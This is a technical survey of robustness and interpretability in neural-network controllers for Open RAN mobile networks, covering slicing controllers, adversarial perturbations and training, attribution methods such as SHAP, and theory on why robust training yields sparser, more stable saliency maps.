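# Robustness and interpretability in AI that controls communication networks: the open problems

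## Learned controllers in communication networks, and what robust and interpretable mean

A learned controller is a model, usually a neural network, whose outputs change the settings of a communication network, such as how much radio spectrum a service receives or which cell serves a phone. Whether an operator can safely leave such a model in charge depends partly on its robustness and interpretability. Robustness is how well the model keeps making acceptable decisions when its inputs are unusual, faulty or deliberately altered. Interpretability is how far an engineer can understand why the model made a decision. Researchers have studied both properties for years, mostly in image classifiers. They know much less about how the two interact in a model that runs part of a mobile network.

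### One decision, from measurement to setting

Several telecom studies of robustness and interpretability use the controller that Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2021) described in *ColO-RAN*, or a close variant of it. It manages a base station that divides a 10 MHz radio channel into 50 physical resource blocks, the units of spectrum and time that the station assigns to users. Under the LTE standard, one block is 180 kHz wide and lasts half a millisecond (*Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization*, 2025). Three slices, each a share of the network reserved for one type of service, compete for the blocks. They carry broadband traffic such as video, machine-type traffic from sensors, and low-latency traffic for uses such as autonomous driving.

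For each slice, the base station measures three key performance indicators (KPIs): the bitrate it transmits, the number of packets it sends, and the size of the downlink buffer, the queue of data waiting to go out to users. The 2021 controller used a count of transport blocks, a lower-level unit of data, where later versions use packets. *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* (2022) describes how these measurements reach the controller in RIC Indication messages and how its commands return in RIC Control messages.

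Between the two messages, the controller collects ten readings of each KPI for each slice, 90 numbers in all, according to *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023). An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data so that a second network can rebuild the original, reduces the 90 numbers to nine. A policy network then turns the nine numbers into an action. The action sets the number of blocks for each slice and the scheduling rule for dividing them among the slice's users: round robin (which serves users in turn), waterfilling or proportional fair. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of the controller that issues a new configuration every 250 ms, so each decision stays in force for 500 half-millisecond intervals.

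Suppose a burst of traffic fills the low-latency buffer. The next readings show the growth, the nine compressed numbers change, and the controller may move some blocks from broadband to the low-latency slice. If it does, broadband users get a lower bitrate, the queue drains, and later readings show both effects. The base station's acknowledgement proves only that the command arrived, so *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of decision engines in network control, treats the acknowledgement and the later change in measurements as separate milestones.

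The allocation that the 2021 controller chose most often was 36 blocks for broadband, 3 for machine-type traffic and 11 for low-latency traffic. An engineer can't tell from that output why the low-latency slice gets 11 blocks and not 5. The layer sizes that Polese and colleagues report imply roughly 50,000 weights in the encoder and policy network together, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many for an engineer to read.

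### How the controller learned its rule

No engineer wrote the rule that produces 36, 3 and 11. The designers used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. At each step $t$ the model receives a state $s_t$ (here, the compressed readings) and takes an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi$. The network moves to a new state and yields a reward $r_t$. Training searches for the policy with the largest discounted sum of rewards,

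$$R(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, explain why this suits networks. Supervised learning needs the correct answer for every training example, and reinforcement learning does without a label for the best action in every network state. It also takes account of the effect that a decision now has on conditions later.

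The reward in the slicing example is a weighted sum of averages:

$$r_t=\sum_{l} w_l\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} i_{m,\,k(l),\,l}$$

Here $i_{m,k(l),l}$ is the $m$-th reading of $k(l)$, the KPI that matters most for slice $l$: bitrate for broadband, packets for machine-type traffic, and buffer size for low latency. The weight $w_l$ is negative for the low-latency slice because a short queue is good. Buffer size is an imperfect proxy for delay, since a queue also empties when users stop requesting data. The weights set priorities among services that compete. In *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), the controller with the best broadband throughput was the worst for machine-type traffic. Fiandrino and colleagues therefore studied two versions in *EXPLORA*, one weighted towards broadband and the other towards low latency.

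Polese and colleagues trained their controller on more than 73 hours of recordings from Colosseum, a large radio emulator, which imitated seven base stations and 42 users in central Rome. They trained it offline, as the Open RAN specifications prescribe, so that a partly trained model would not try out actions on customers' traffic. This precaution is sensible, but it means the controller first handles live traffic only after training.

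### Where the controller sits

A radio access network, or RAN, consists of the antennas, base stations and software that connect phones to a mobile operator's core network. Suppliers traditionally sold each base station as a closed unit. Automation existed, but *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the operator could set a performance target and had limited control over how the supplier's software met it. Open RAN divides the base station into parts from different suppliers, with open interfaces between them. Five operators founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to develop this architecture. A radio unit handles the radio signal, a distributed unit schedules transmissions and does further signal processing, and a central unit manages connections and links the RAN to the core.

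Two RAN Intelligent Controllers, or RICs, host control applications that independent suppliers can write. The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps, including the slicing controller. This RIC exchanges measurements and commands with the base station over the E2 interface. The non-real-time RIC hosts slower applications called rApps, trains models, and sends policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface.

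| Timescale | What acts | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 s | rApps on the non-real-time RIC | Model training, policies across many cells |
| 10 ms to 1 s | xApps on the near-real-time RIC | Slice shares, choice of scheduling rule, handover |
| Below 10 ms | The distributed unit's own scheduler | Which user transmits in each slot |

Third-party control at the fastest level is still a proposal. Researchers have designed applications called dApps that would run inside the base station, because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than a scheduling decision allows. Accounts differ on the middle range. *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (Brik, Chergui and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 10 to 100 ms, which would exclude a 250 ms loop, while *dApps* (2025) places slicing and scheduling policy at 10 to 1,000 ms, as most other descriptions do.

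This arrangement affects interpretability in two ways. First, time is limited. Li and colleagues point out that collecting data, sending it, waiting, acting and observing the result all share the same interval. If an engineer wants an explanation before the action takes effect, it has to fit within that interval too. Second, the levels share responsibility for decisions. In an energy-saving example from I and colleagues, an rApp works out how far an antenna array can shrink without harming service, and an xApp then picks a configuration within those limits. The reason the xApp chose a small array may therefore lie partly in the rApp.

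### What can go wrong with the inputs

Unlike an image classifier, which is right or wrong about a label, a controller has no single right action, so a claim that it is robust needs a standard for acceptable behavior, such as a limit on the low-latency queue. Errors can also build up over time. Soundrarajan and colleagues stress that each decision's outcome becomes the input to the next, which makes controllers much harder to verify than classifiers.

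The most ordinary threat is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It may occur even when every reading is accurate and nobody is at fault. The 2021 controller was trained on traffic in which broadband users each drew 4 Mbit/s, while the sensors and low-latency users drew less than 0.1 Mbit/s. A network where everyone draws 1.5 Mbit/s is very different from that, and Polese and colleagues found that their model performed worse after such a change in traffic than after a change in radio conditions.

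Telemetry reports can also arrive late, at irregular intervals or with entries missing. Polese and colleagues trained the autoencoder for this on data in which they had set a random number of entries to zero. This remedy is limited because zero is also a legitimate reading in raw telemetry, so an empty queue can be distinguished from a lost report only by the surrounding numbers.

Deliberate manipulation is the threat that machine-learning research has studied most. Fiandrino, Attanasio and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Native Explainable and Robust AI in 6G Networks*, sort attacks by what the attacker knows: everything about the model and its training data (white-box), part of it (grey-box) or nothing (black-box). A basic white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how the model's error $L$ would respond to a small change in each input and then moves every input by a fixed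 amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

A perturbation that makes an image slightly grainy may turn telemetry into nonsense, such as a slice that transmits at a high bitrate but sends no packets. A valid perturbation is an altered input that could occur in a real network under its protocols and physics. An intruder who edits messages inside the RIC can write any value, but a simple plausibility filter would catch impossible ones, so valid perturbations are the more serious test.

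### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against manipulation is adversarial training: training on inputs altered, within a set limit, to cause the most error. Its standard objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the permitted alteration $\delta$ to a training example $x$, with correct answer $y$, that makes the model $f_\theta$ err most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to make the average of these worst errors as small as possible. Trainers cannot solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate the solution with a few steps of an attack like the one above. In image work, the permitted set $\Delta(x)$ usually contains every alteration that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

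A controller has no correct answer $y$. One natural translation replaces the error with the long-run reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta_t\in\Delta(s_t)}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t).$$

The policy acts on the altered reading $s_t+\delta_t$, while the network continues from the true state $s_t$. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest reward under the most damaging alterations the limit allows.

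Almost everything specific to telecoms depends on the choice of $\Delta$. If the designer lets each of the 90 scaled readings move by $\epsilon$, some of the training is wasted on combinations that no base station could report. A small $\epsilon$ also leaves out most distribution shift, because a new mix of traffic can change many readings by a large amount at once. It may leave out missing entries too, because the zero that replaces an entry may be far from its true value. Adversarial training therefore directly targets manipulation, and only experiments can show whether it helps with the other two threats.

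### Explanations after the fact, and controllers an engineer can read

Researchers define interpretability and explainability differently. Brik and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a person can predict a model's output from its input, and use explainability to refer to the mechanism behind that output. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino and colleagues treat explainability as the broader term. In practice, it matters more whether a method explains a model that people can't understand directly or uses one that they can.

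Most after-the-fact explanations are attributions, which score each input by its influence on one decision. For an image, researchers draw the scores, one per pixel, as a saliency map. The attribution that takes the least compute is the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one input changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output through the layers, using the weights and activations to divide the output's value among the inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

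SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. With $N$ the set of $n$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is its average contribution over all subsets $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

Here $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The number of subsets doubles with every added input. Nine compressed numbers have 512 subsets and 90 raw readings have about $10^{27}$, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the Shapley values.

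A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change that would have altered the decision. For example, the low-latency slice would have received 9 blocks rather than 11 if its buffer had held a fifth less data. Engineers tend to reason this way about faults, but the explanation helps only if the change could occur, which again raises the problem of valid perturbations.

The decision rule in a readable controller is itself a tree, a formula or a program that an engineer can inspect. AT&T, for example, configures base stations with Auric, a system built on decision trees. Such a system differs from a surrogate, which is a tree that researchers train to imitate a neural network. The network still makes the decisions, so the surrogate is only as good as its imitation. The trees in *EXPLORA* imitated the slicing controller poorly, matching its actions in fewer than 60 percent of cases.

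### What makes an explanation good

Researchers judge explanations by several qualities, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

An explanation is sparse if it concentrates on a few inputs. Brik and colleagues call the lack of sparsity ambiguity. They measure it by converting the attribution scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to one and computing the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. With nine inputs, $H$ is zero if one input has the entire share and reaches its maximum, $\log 9\approx 2.2$, if all nine shares are equal.

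Stability has two versions. Input-side stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the decision does not. For an explanation $\Phi$, one looks near $x$ for the input $x'$, with the same decision, that gives the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Output-side stability instead divides by the change in the model's output scores, $\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$. This version is fairer when the model is very sensitive to its input, because if a small change in the buffer reading changes the scores a lot, the explanation should change too.

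Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used. The usual tests delete inputs. If an explanation is faithful, removing the highest-scoring inputs should change the model's output a great deal (Brik and colleagues list this as comprehensiveness), and keeping only those inputs should change it little (sufficiency). Deletion normally means setting a value to zero, which in telemetry can produce an impossible input, as already described. The model's response to such an input may reveal little about its response to real ones.

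An explanation is useful to an engineer if it helps them trace a fault, predict what the controller will do next, or decide whether to override it. Testing this takes a trial with engineers, because no formula applied to the model and its input can establish it.

A toy controller shows that an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others. The controller gives the low-latency slice extra blocks whenever the larger of two scaled readings, buffer $b$ and packet count $p$, exceeds 0.4, so its score is $\max(b,p)$. An explanation method that always names the buffer is perfectly sparse and stable, but it is wrong whenever the packet count is larger. The gradient correctly attributes the score entirely to the buffer at $b=0.51$ and $p=0.50$, and entirely to the packet count at $b=0.50$ and $p=0.51$. The explanation has reversed although the decision is the same, and it has changed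 100 times as much as the input. Relative to the change in output, the explanation's change is unbounded, because the score is 0.51 both times. Whether an explanation counts as correct also depends on the test. If the buffer reading is deleted in the first case, the packet count keeps the score at 0.50, so a deletion test would rate the buffer as barely important.

In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino and colleagues applied SHAP to the slicing controller and judged it extremely precise about which inputs mattered, but the explanations were not useful. The inputs were the autoencoder's compressed numbers, which don't correspond to anything an engineer can measure, and the calculation could take hours, while the controller acts several times a second.

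### The problem as researchers posed it in 2022

In a 2022 paper, Fiandrino, Attanasio and colleagues brought robustness and interpretability together for mobile networks. They assumed that sixth-generation (6G) networks would be too complex for people to run unaided, so engineers would have to trust the AI models and understand their logic. They objected that the available tools came from other fields, largely from work on images.

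Explanation tools work less well on network traffic than on images because people find traffic data harder to interpret. A doctor can judge whether a highlighted patch of an X-ray is relevant to a disease. A highlighted stretch of traffic load conveys much less, and Fiandrino and colleagues argued that it doesn't connect the model's behaviour with the nature of the data or show which patterns cause errors. Blanking out part of the input, which does little harm in an image, also disrupts the time order that a traffic series depends on. They illustrated the argument with a model that forecasts mobile traffic.

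Existing attack methods were also poorly suited to communication networks. They could produce a negative traffic load, which is impossible. They also assumed that an attacker could alter the inputs at will. To lower the load that a base station observes, an attacker would have to jam many transmissions, knowing exactly when they occur and how the radio channels are changing. Formal verifiers, which try to prove that a model satisfies a stated property for all inputs in a range, had been tested only on simple neural networks and popular image datasets. The exact methods scaled badly, and the faster ones raised false alarms.

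The paper attributes the difficulty of verification partly to deep learning being stochastic, unlike deterministic software. This part of its diagnosis is weaker than the rest, because a trained neural network with fixed weights normally computes the same output from the same input. The model's size and the lack of a written specification for a good slicing decision are more convincing explanations.

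The paper also claims, almost in passing, that robustness and interpretability support each other, and this claim matters more for what follows. Understanding a model should show engineers how to strengthen it, and testing it with altered inputs should reveal which patterns it handles badly. The paper suggests, for example, that engineers could use both kinds of tool together to find out whether a model has learned too much from outliers, and whether those outliers were genuine or forged. This is plausible, but the forecasting example did not test it.

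That was the position four years ago, and some of it is out of date. In 2023, *EXPLORA* offered explanations designed for radio controllers, and in 2025 Soundrarajan and colleagues proposed a decision tree as a run-time check, which separately tests a controller's decisions while the network runs. But in August 2026, Lu and colleagues still counted robustness and explainability among the strict requirements for a learned controller in a production network. The range of experimental setups has also stayed narrow. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) again divides 50 resource blocks among the same three types of slice, so results that look independent may come from the same experimental design.

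Several questions remain open. Does adversarial training change a model's explanations, and if it makes them sparser or more stable, does it also make them more faithful? Would an effect found in images also appear in a table of 90 readings, where neighbouring numbers have different units and physical limits restrict which values can occur together? Do explanations help engineers find the inputs on which a controller fails, as the 2022 paper supposed? How much performance or robustness, if any, does an operator lose by choosing a readable controller? Can a single test apply a valid perturbation and record the decision, the effect on users and the change in the explanation?

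## Theory: what robust training does to a model's gradients

The adversarial training objective has no term for explanations, yet robust image classifiers tend to have clearer and sparser saliency maps than ordinary ones. Theorists trying to explain this have mostly studied the gradient, because it is the easiest attribution to analyze mathematically. They can identify a cause and the conditions it depends on, but they can't predict how large the effect will be in a particular controller. Nearly all the results so far are about classifiers.

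### A linear overload detector

Suppose a detector warns of overload in a slice by adding up three scaled readings, the buffer size $x_1$, the packet count $x_2$ and the bitrate $x_3$:

$$f(x)=2.0\,x_1+0.3\,x_2-0.3\,x_3$$

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold $c$. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, $w=(2.0,\,0.3,\,-0.3)$, for every input, so a detector with fewer non-zero weights has a sparser explanation.

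An adversary who can move each reading by at most $\epsilon$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$. The adversary can make that choice separately for every reading, so the largest possible shift is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\delta_i=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The sum of absolute values, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, is the $\ell_1$ norm. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the shift is $0.1\times(2.0+0.3+0.3)=0.26$. If the designer drops the two small weights, the shift falls to 0.20.

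Let $y$ be $+1$ for overload and $-1$ otherwise, and let $\ell$ be a loss that falls as the score moves further to the correct side of the threshold. Adversarial training then minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(y\,(f(x)-c)-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big).$$

Each unit of weight reduces the model's safety margin by $\epsilon$, however small the weight already is. Robust training keeps a weight only if it prevents more errors than the lost margin causes. Weights on weakly informative inputs don't, so they go to exactly zero, which is why robustly trained models tend to rely on few inputs.

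The result depends on how the designer limits the adversary. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the largest shift is $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$, or 0.204. Dropping the small weights then reduces the shift by only 0.004, compared with 0.06 before, so there is little pressure to drop them. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, 2024) treats this as a general duality in which the norm that limits the perturbation determines which norm of the gradient the training penalises.

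It also matters whether the perturbations are valid. Suppose packet count and bitrate can only rise or fall together, by equal amounts. The terms $0.3\,x_2$ and $-0.3\,x_3$ then cancel in any change that could occur. The largest valid shift is 0.20 even with all three weights, so there is no longer a reason to drop the small ones. Some of the sparsity that adversarial training produces may therefore be a response to inputs that no base station could report.

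### From the linear detector to a two-layer network

The gradient of a neural network varies from input to input, so the argument above does not carry over directly. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The paper treats a problem with two classes, labelled 0 and 1.

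Their starting point is a way to split the worst-case error in two. Take an example with label 0, a score between 0 and 1, and the absolute error $|f(x)-y|$ as the loss. The adversary looks for the highest score within distance $\epsilon$, so the worst error is

$$\sup_{B_\epsilon(x)} f \;=\; f(x)+\Big[\sup_{B_\epsilon(x)} f-f(x)\Big],$$

where $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of permitted inputs around $x$ and sup means the highest value in that set. The first term is the ordinary error. The term in brackets is the amount by which the adversary can raise the score. For label 1, the corresponding term is the amount by which the adversary can lower it. Averaging the bracketed terms over the data and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives a quantity called the nonlocal total variation, $\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f)$. Lunk and colleagues train the network to minimise

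$$\text{average loss}+\epsilon_n\,\mathrm{TV}_{\epsilon_n}(f)+\lambda_n R(\theta),$$

where $R(\theta)$ is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

For a very small $\epsilon$, a smooth function looks linear near $x$. The derivation for the overload detector then applies locally, and the bracketed term is close to $\epsilon\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1$. Lunk and colleagues let the amount of data and the number of hidden neurons $m_n$ go to infinity while $\epsilon_n$ and $\lambda_n$ go to zero, under the conditions

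$$\frac{\log^{3/2} n}{\epsilon_n\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\epsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\epsilon_n}\to\alpha,\quad 0<\alpha<\infty .$$

They prove that, with probability one, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function with the lowest achievable average loss which, among all such functions, minimises

$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

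Here $\mu$ is the data distribution, and the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any infinitely wide network that represents $f$. For a linear score the expression reduces to $\lVert w\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2$, a penalty known in statistics for setting the weights on weak inputs to zero.

The proof subtracts the lowest achievable loss from the objective and divides the result by $\epsilon_n$. Any excess loss then grows without bound as $\epsilon_n$ shrinks, so the limit must be as accurate as possible. Among equally accurate functions, only the penalty determines which one is selected. The theorem needs several assumptions, most of which fit a radio controller poorly.

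| Assumption | How it fits a radio controller |
|---|---|
| Training examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution | Successive readings depend on each other and on earlier actions |
| Each class has a continuous density, and together the two densities are positive everywhere in a bounded region | Empty queues put many readings at exactly zero, and some combinations cannot occur |
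| There are two classes | The slicing controller chooses among many allocations |
| The network has one hidden ReLU layer | An encoder followed by a policy network is deeper |
| Training reaches the minimum of the objective, or comes close enough | Ordinary training gives no such guarantee |
| The perturbation limit and weight decay shrink at the same rate | Engineers normally fix both |
| The loss changes at a bounded rate with the score, and constant classifiers are strictly worse than the best | Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, qualifies if both classes occur; a reward is a different object |
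| Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm reaches the lowest achievable loss | Nobody can check this from telemetry alone |

The objective is also closely related to adversarial training, but the two are identical only in special cases. The split above is exact for absolute error as long as scores stay between 0 and 1. If the model outputs only 0 or 1, measuring absolute error is the same as counting mistakes. For cross-entropy the two objectives differ, although Lunk and colleagues got similar results from them in experiments.

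The required rates are also demanding. One permitted choice is $m_n=n$ and $\epsilon_n=\lambda_n=n^{-1/3}$. With a million examples, this gives $\epsilon_n=0.01$, but the quantity that has to approach zero is still about 5. The theorem describes the result of training with unlimited data and implies little about training on a data set of realistic size.

A less obvious limitation is that often only one function achieves the lowest loss. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score, so where the data density is positive everywhere, as the theorem assumes, at most one function can do so, and the gradient penalty can't affect which function is selected in the limit. With absolute error, the best functions can differ only in regions where both classes are equally likely. Lunk and colleagues illustrate their result with data of this kind, where the best classifier isn't unique within a strip.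 Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary through the strip, while robust training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on a single input. The penalty may still matter for finite data and a fixed $\epsilon$, as in practice, but the evidence then comes from experiments, and the theorem is only a possible explanation for their results.

A gradient with a small $\ell_1$ norm need not be sparse. The gradients $(0.3,0,0)$ and $(0.1,0.1,0.1)$ both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.3, but only the first is sparse. The penalty tends to favour the first kind when one input carries more information per unit than the others, as in the linear detector, but the theorem does not limit the number of non-zero entries. The mechanism also fits tests on images by Lunk and colleagues, who found that neither weight decay nor training against Euclidean perturbations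 made gradients sparser, as expected from the difference between 0.004 and 0.06.

### Why a steady decision can have an unsteady explanation

An engineer who compares explanations from one moment to the next also needs them to be stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived a bound on input-side stability for a model with a single layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function of one number. By the chain rule, the gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Write $s=w\cdot x$ for the original input and $s'=w\cdot x'$ for a slightly altered one. The explanation changes by

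$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert=|H'(s')-H'(s)|\,\lVert w\rVert .$$

The mean value theorem states that $H'(s')-H'(s)=H''(\xi)(s'-s)$ for some $\xi$ between $s$ and $s'$. The difference $s'-s$ equals $w\cdot(x'-x)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Together these steps give

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\Big(\sup_z|H''(z)|\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

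The explanation is stable if the score curves little and the weights are small. If the overload detector passes its score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, the largest curvature is about 0.096 and the factor in front of $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ is 0.40. Removing the two small weights makes the explanation sparser but only lowers this factor to 0.38, so sparsity and stability are largely separate even in this simple model.

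Bhusal and colleagues derived a similar bound for integrated gradients, an attribution that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input $u$ to $x$ and multiplies the result by $x-u$. The factor there is

$$\sup|H'|\,\lVert w\rVert+\tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert,$$

so the steepness of the score matters in addition to its curvature. Neither bound covers the ReLU networks in the theorem of Lunk and colleagues. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps and its second derivative does not exist.

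It might seem that adversarial training would deliver low curvature anyway, because it makes predictions nearly constant around each training example. But the objective limits how high the loss can go near an example, and a function can stay within narrow limits while its slope swings back and forth. Consider a score that depends on one reading,

$$f(x)=1+0.01\sin(100x),$$

with an alarm whenever the score is positive. The alarm is always on and the score stays between 0.99 and 1.01. The gradient is $\cos(100x)$. It equals $+1$ at $x=0$ and $-1$ at $x\approx0.031$, although the score is exactly 1 at both points. An engineer would read that a fuller buffer supports the alarm and, a moment later, that it counts against it. Since the output hasn't changed at all, this explanation has the worst possible output-side stability.

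Shrinking the score doesn't fix this. If training halves every score, it also halves every gradient, so the same change in input changes the explanation half as much, and input-side stability improves. The ratio of the explanation's change to the score's change stays the same. If output-side stability is measured using the explanation's percentage change, it gets worse, because that percentage stays the same while the score changes half as much. Bhusal and colleagues found this combination in image classifiers, where adversarial training improved input-side stability and tended to worsen output-side stability.

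### Gradients that follow the data

Robust models' saliency maps often resemble the picture they explain, and sparsity alone does not account for that. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, traced the resemblance to geometry. They defined the robustness $\rho(x)$ of a classifier at $x$ as the Euclidean distance to the nearest input with a different decision. For a linear score $w\cdot x$ with its threshold at zero, that distance is

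$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\delta| ,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. Robustness is therefore greatest when the gradient points along the input, and in an image such a gradient looks like the picture itself.

This account and the $\ell_1$ account can favour different models. Suppose all three readings of the overload detector are 0.5. A detector with equal weights $(1,1,1)$ has its gradient exactly along the input, and its Euclidean robustness is 0.87. A detector with weights $(2,0,0)$ has a Euclidean robustness of 0.50. If the adversary's change to each reading is limited separately, both detectors have a robustness of 0.50. Alignment therefore favours explanations that spread over all the informative readings, while the $\ell_1$ penalty is at best neutral towards them.

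The relation is looser for nonlinear models. A nonzero threshold $c$ is enough to break the equality. In a ReLU network, the score is $x\cdot\nabla f(x)$ plus a term from the network's biases, the constants added at each neuron, and that term can be large. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths. More robust networks had higher median alignment on both handwritten digits, where the rise eventually levelled off, and ImageNet photographs. For individual photographs, however, they saw no correlation between robustness and alignment. An engineer who explains one decision at a time therefore cannot rely on the trend in the medians.

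Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability, because alignment depends on how one represents the data. This warning matters more for telemetry than for images. If an engineer subtracts the average from every buffer reading and adjusts the threshold to compensate, the detector makes the same decisions with the same gradient, but its alignment changes. A score that depends on such a choice can't measure how well anyone understands the controller.

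Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, replaced the single input with the set of realistic inputs. They assume that real data lie on a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small perturbation then has a part along the surface and a part that leaves it. For a small random perturbation $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the score changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the average squared change is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. The same calculation for the part that leaves the surface gives

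$$\frac{\text{average squared change from leaving the surface}}{\text{average squared change overall}}\approx\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. A model is therefore relatively insensitive to unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient lies close to the surface. In a network, such a gradient describes combinations of readings that can actually change together.

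Adversarial training doesn't distinguish realistic directions from unrealistic ones, so it isn't obvious why it would have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity in other directions without losing accuracy on real data. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity off the surface fell first while accuracy held up. With still stronger training, the models also lost sensitivity along the surface, accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients became less like the data again. So more robustness doesn't always improve explanations, even for images. Srinivas and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the effect.

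The conflict between this account and sparsity shows up when KPIs are correlated. Suppose a weak radio signal caused every overload in the training data, so that the count of retransmitted packets was always 0.9 times the buffer reading. The data then lie on a line in the direction $(1,\,0.9)$, and all pairs of weights with $w_1+0.9\,w_2=1$ give the same scores on them. The pair with the smallest Euclidean length is $(0.55,\,0.50)$, which points along the line. The pair with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(1,\,0)$, which uses only the buffer reading and has 45 percent of its squared length off the line. Limiting the perturbation to each reading separately pushes the model towards the sparse gradient, while limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length pushes it towards the gradient that points along the line.

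### Features that share neurons

The accounts so far describe how the score depends on the inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) examine what happens inside the network. They build on the idea that a network represents each learned feature, such as an edge or a texture, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

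Overlapping features interfere. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an adversary activates each of them by 0.1, the target appears active by $50\times0.1\times0.1=0.5$, although each contribution is only 0.01. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many interfering features at once, so the network can use its biases to suppress the usual small errors. An adversary can activate them together, and the resulting perturbation would look like noise because it consists of many unrelated features.

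Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present. Networks trained on rarer features packed more of them together, and most were more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In the networks they compared directly, the ordinary one had about twice the interference of the robust one.

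The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is indirect because nobody can yet measure superposition there or change it at will. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, and found that the autoencoders were more accurate on more robust networks. Less superposition would produce this result, but a robust network that simply discards detail might also have activations that are easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis accept that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes.

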